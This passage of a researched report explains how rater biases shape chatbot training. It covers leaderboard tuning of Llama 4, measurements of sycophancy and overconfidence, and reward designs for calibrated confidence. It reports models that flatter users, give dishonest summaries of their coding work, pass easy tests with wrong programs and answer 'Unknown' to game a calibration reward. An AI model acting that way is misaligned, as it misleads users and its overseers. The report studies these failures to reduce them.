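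A calm, factual answer that counts as neutral in this test can still sound completely certain, because enthusiasm is different from confidence. Like most preference datasets, the vote data also doesn't include any measure of how much the voters trust algorithms.

### The experimental version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the high LMArena ranking of one of them, Maverick. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one the public could download. It came second overall and fifth after LMArena controlled for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

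LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, which showed that it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. The site said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labelled the model as experimental and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

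The gap between the two versions is much larger than the effect of the style adjustment, so length and formatting probably explain only part of it. Ranks are a rough measure, though, because many models have nearly the same score. The rest of the gap could come from style features the site had not measured or from answers that were actually more useful. A journalist who read the released comparisons for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently preferred Llama 4's wordy and often incorrect answers. That is one reader's impression, but experts could test it by checking the same answers, much as Hosking and colleagues checked their crowd workers' judgements.

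Developers can also gain an advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the site before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the true value, on average. If the versions differ in style, the developer will also tend to pick the style that voters like most. Choosing a model this way is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers.

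Singh and colleagues also trained models with different shares of training data from the site. When they raised that share from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have learned what voters like, but it may also have become better at answering the kinds of questions they ask. Several members of the team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The site's operators accepted some of the team's criticisms but disputed some of its figures.

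### Sycophancy and honesty in newer models

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Developers say their newer models are less sycophantic than earlier ones. OpenAI reported significant progress against sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than both its own earlier models and other companies' leading models, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). In June, Anthropic said sycophancy and hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

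Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In its analysis, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The average rate can therefore be much lower than the rate in subjects where neither the user nor a rater can easily check the advice.

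Honesty about completed work is a separate problem from sycophancy, and raters often have to take a model's report of its work on trust. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, puts Claude Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, much lower than Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%.

Progress on overconfidence is harder to judge. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 46% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and hallucinated on 49%. For an October version, the rates were 44% and 52%. If both rates cover all the questions, the models declined to answer only about one in twenty, although they were wrong about half the time. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so these figures are only a baseline for newer models.

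Developers choose their own tests, so readers can't use these figures to rank one company's models against another's. Automatic classifiers may also miss some sycophancy, since the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured sycophantic answers more than people did. A model can also become less sycophantic even if its raters are as biased as before, because its developer can train directly against sycophancy while users keep voting for sycophantic answers.

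Laboratories still collect information from ordinary users, but they reveal little about how they use it. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI listed information from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.2 but did not say whether this included their preferences. Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests of models, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. If a laboratory uses such a test to decide which version to release, voters' biases can shape the chatbot that people use even if no votes are used to train it.

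## Tests of ways to reduce the distortion

Developers can counter these biases while raters work, when checking the data, when converting raters' choices into rewards, or by replacing human raters with another kind of judge. The largest measured improvements come from rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately. That method requires questions whose answers a program can check, which are the questions where raters matter least.

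### Helping raters find errors

In the worked example about the faulty program, the confident wrong answer won because raters noticed only 20% of errors. Bonuses did not make people more accurate in Beck's experiment, but an AI assistant that looks up facts or points out mistakes might. However, raters may start to accept the assistant's verdict without checking it.

Suppose a rater working alone notices 40% of errors and an assistant flags 60%. If the rater keeps checking, and the two miss errors independently, together they catch 76%. A rater who stops checking and relies on the assistant catches 60%, which is better than working alone. But if the assistant flags only 30% of errors, a rater who relies on it catches fewer than they would alone. This hypothetical example leaves out false alarms, which would lead the rater to reject right answers. The rater and the assistant may also tend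 to miss the same errors, in which case 76% is too high.

Villavicencio and colleagues found that people checked less for themselves when an AI displayed a confidence score for each step of its argument. Palod and colleagues found that showing people arguments for and against an answer made them somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. An assistant that argues against an answer may therefore help more than one that only scores it, though neither experiment tested raters producing training data.

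Raters could also judge an answer later, after seeing its outcome. The users in Liang's shopping experiment rewarded false claims because they couldn't inspect the products. If they had rated the answers after the product arrived, they would have known that the feature was missing. Users would also have known by then that the chatbot had falsely reported a successful booking. Waiting raises the detection rate without requiring raters to be more sceptical or expert. But it slows training down, and many answers have no clear outcome. Luck also affects outcomes, so a rater might give sound medical advice a low rating because the patient got worse anyway. A developer could simulate the outcome to avoid the wait, but the quality of the ratings would then depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

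### Changing the question

Preference data can make a reward model inaccurate even when raters see everything, if they weigh what they see differently than the training formula assumes. Researchers usually change the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer.

The participants compared short stretches of driving in a simple grid game, where a vehicle lost a point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the stretch that earns more points. Another assumes that they prefer the stretch with less regret, which is the points the vehicle gives up by departing from the best possible play. A stretch in which the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination can earn more points than another stretch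 but also have more regret.

The team tried to move people towards each rule by displaying the points or the regret, by teaching people to calculate them, and by rewording the question:

| What the team changed | People per group | Moved answers towards the points rule | Moved answers towards the regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
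| Taught the rule in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Possibly, but may be chance |

Showing raters the figures is impractical, because a developer who already knew the true reward would not need raters. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to favour the regret rule was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

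The interventions had side effects. People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then moved to another reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned the points rule. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one reworded question reliably moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant to encourage. People who learned the points rule in that version followed it more closely, but reward functions fitted to their answers performed comparatively poorly, so making raters conform to a formula doesn't guarantee better training.

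Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between these rules largely disappears when a rater judges a single chatbot answer. The difference should matter more for agents that carry out long tasks. Hosking's raters missed errors even when asked about them directly, and rewording won't help with such errors either.

### Giving some raters more weight

A developer could count skilled raters' votes more heavily. If raters make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the best weight for a vote is

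weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one of the better raters outvotes three of the weaker ones combined. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the developer should count that rater's vote for the opposite answer.

To estimate p, the developer needs test questions with known answers, but a person's skill on those questions may not carry over to answers that nobody can check. Most of Beck's participants caught copying errors but missed errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot, a difference that a single weight per person would not capture.

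Weighting by raters' confidence is riskier. Access to a chatbot made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident even though half of its answers were wrong. If persuasive wrong answers affect raters the same way, weighting by confidence would give the most influence to the raters who were fooled.

### Auditing the raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for bias that comes from raters' working conditions. They start from a simple calculation of how much a shared influence shifts the data:

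shift in preference = share of judgements affected × average shift in those judgements

If stress affects 20% of judgements and makes a certain kind of answer 15 percentage points more likely to win those, that kind of answer becomes 3 percentage points more likely to win overall. An even contest would become 53 to 47, and the reward model would score that kind of answer 0.12 points higher. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the effect.

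Raters who work for the same vendor may also err together, which makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. For groups of n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within each group,

effective number of raters = actual number ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200 and ratings within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the data contain as much information as ratings from 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift but makes it harder to measure.

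Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts choices held out of training. This test would not reveal the raters' bias if the same raters made those choices, because a model that has learned the bias will score well.

Direct evidence is hard to get because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the raters, and they usually lack records of workload, breaks or earlier exposure to distressing material. The proposed audit therefore looks for indirect signs, such as preferences that drift during a session. Outsiders would also test finished models with 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others purely factual, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user. The planned pilot compares three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It can show whether the measurements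 are reliable, but not whether stressed raters caused any difference.

Raters' attitudes to AI should be easier to record than their stress, because a developer can ask about them once, before work begins. Beck and colleagues needed only six questions. They lost some people between the survey and the task, but a developer with a regular workforce should lose fewer. The developer could then plant known errors in the work and compare how many of them raters with different attitudes catch. Some raters might answer the survey with what they thought an AI company wanted to hear. The developer would also learn little about sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found no reliable link between people's traits and their preference for it.

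### Correcting the reward model

A developer can still correct the reward model after biased choices have entered the data. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether reward models favour answers that express high confidence. They made two copies of each answer in a standard test set, then added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even for answers that the test set labels as the worse of a pair.

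Their first remedy, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on such copies. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.) The training minimises

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the score for an answer with high or low confidence attached. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the answer that won the original comparison and low confidence on the one that lost.

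PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores 1 point above that average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

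Neither method needs new labels, which saves money but also limits them, because they treat an answer as good if raters preferred it or the reward model scores it highly. In the example of the faulty program, 64% of raters chose the wrong explanation, so both methods would encourage the model to be more confident in it. Another weakness of PPO-C is that its formula is a straight line in s, so the model always gets the highest reward by stating either 0% or 100%, even when its honest estimate is 60%.

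The results are mixed. Leng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets and report that both methods generally reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy. General conversation scores hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M cut Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with training on the uncorrected reward model. But when Llama had to answer the same problems without reasoning first, it got only 10% to 12% right, and its calibration error stayed above 80 points with both methods.

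In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and found no clear benefit. The calibration error was 32.6 points with PPO-M and 36.1 with PPO-C, compared with 34.6 for a model simply asked for its confidence. Accuracy was also lower with both methods. The team was comparing them with its own competing method, but the result fits the objection that approval is a poor substitute for correctness.

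Fein and colleagues instead removed the penalty on hedges from inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The team averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain versions of the same answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. After scaling this direction to length 1, as p, they subtracted it from every new answer:

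corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how strongly the hedging direction is present. If the product is 3, an α of 0.5 reduces it to 1.5, an α of 1 reduces it to 0, and an α of 1.5 overshoots to −1.5.

The correction reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models. Every model then tended to favour the plain wording on questions where it could identify the right answer and the hedged wording where it could not. The models therefore already held some information about how likely they were to be right, which the penalty had masked. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1% on average.

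How much to remove depends on the model. The team also applied the method to its test of stated confidence, with these correlations between the confidence level that each reward model preferred and its success at finding the right answer:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
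| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for two others, so a developer would have to tune the correction on questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

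The method also failed on sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made reward models less likely to agree with users, whether the users were right or wrong. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived avoids this problem only if the developer can tell which beliefs are false.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Where a program can check the answer, a developer can reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues asked a model for an answer and a confidence c, and gave it this reward:

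- log(c) if the answer was right
- log(1 − c) if the answer was wrong

The reward is very low for a wrong answer given with high confidence, and for a right answer given with very low confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward for stating confidence c is p × log(c) + (1 − p) × log(1 − c), which is highest when c equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

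On TriviaQA, training reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 34.6 points to 2.3. Its score for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63% because the team held each answer fixed when rewarding the confidence attached to it. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. Calibration error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 29 on common-sense questions.

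Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained answers and confidence together. Their reward is

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right. Stating 40% earns 0.16 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so an honest attempt always pays better. The team proved that the reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

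They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, once with this reward and once with the usual one, which depends only on whether the answer is correct. Calibration error was 37 points with the usual reward and 3 with theirs, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, calibration error was 40 points for the original model, 46 after training with the usual reward, and 21 after training with theirs.

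The rise from 40 to 46 shows that a model can become more overconfident without human raters. A reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess as much credit as an answer the model is sure of, and it penalizes a wrong guess no more than an admission of ignorance. Part of the overconfidence in commercial chatbots may therefore come from automatic checks rather than from human raters who prefer confident prose.

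A small change to the formula can backfire. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, multiplied the penalty for inaccurate confidence by a number k. A model that states its true chance p then earns on average

p − k × p × (1 − p)

When k is 1, this equals p², which is never negative. But if k is 2, it is negative whenever p is below one half, so on a hard question the model gets more reward on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. A reward of 1 for correctness plus the logarithmic rule has the same flaw when p is below about 65%.

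The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each reward on questions like those in Damani's experiment. It answered these shares correctly:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with confidence penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with confidence penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

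Some of the lost answers became replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a wrong guess, but the model could have answered a fifth of the hard questions correctly. The loss of accuracy is also hard to predict. With k at 2, accuracy hardly changed on one set of math problems and fell to almost zero on another.

Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction that was punished less. A developer of medical software might prefer a model that errs towards underconfidence.

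All three teams trained models to state their confidence as a number, whereas chatbots mostly convey confidence through tone. A model could learn to report 40% confidence and still write as if it were an expert. Later training on human preferences might also undo the improvement, because people in Kim's medical experiment were less willing to reuse a system that hedged in the first person.

### Allowing for what raters believe

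Lang and Forré's belief models leave the ratings unchanged but change what a developer infers from them. Suppose raters care only about correctness and think a confident answer has an 80% chance of being right and a hedged one 40%. If they rate the confident answer 1 point higher, correctness must be worth 2.5 points to them, which is 1 divided by the 0.4 difference in probability. If tests show that both kinds of answer are right 60% of the time, the developer should give them equal rewards.

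The developer could collect these beliefs by asking raters to estimate each answer's chance of being right, as Steyvers and colleagues did in their experiments. This would take raters more time, and the developer would have to repeat the work as raters got used to a new model. The calculation fails if raters like confident prose for its own sake.

### Replacing the raters

AI judges don't get tired and cost far less than people, but they also have biases about algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* adapted experiments by Castelo and by Dietvorst to eight models from 2024. The models rated their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 across 27 tasks. They gave human experts an average of 5 to 31 points more than algorithms, and five of the eight favoured the human in every task.

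In the betting experiment, where the models saw each adviser's record before choosing, they favoured the algorithm instead. One adviser had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human had the better record in half of the trials. An unbiased judge would have chosen the algorithm half the time, but the models chose it 70% of the time when predicting students' performance. When the researchers called both advisers algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels probably caused the bias.

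The researchers repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models were much better at betting on the stronger adviser, and their remaining preference for the algorithm could be due to chance. Their average trust ratings were nearly neutral, but they now rated the algorithm above the human more often than below it. A correction fitted to the 2024 models' ratings would therefore have pushed the newer models' ratings further in the wrong direction.

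As with human raters, such a bias matters mainly when an AI judge compares different kinds of sources, such as a person's verdict and a program's, or human writing and a model's. AI judges can also pass on other preferences to the models they help train. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a model trained on such ratings could pick up a bias that began with the human raters used to train the judge.

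Automatic checks don't depend on the judge's opinion. In the example of the faulty program, a test that saves two records at the same moment could show which fix works, however confident each explanation sounds. The check has to be thorough, since Wen's models learned to pass two easy tests with programs that were still wrong. No comparable test exists for advice about a friend who has stopped replying, so a person or an AI model still has to judge those answers.
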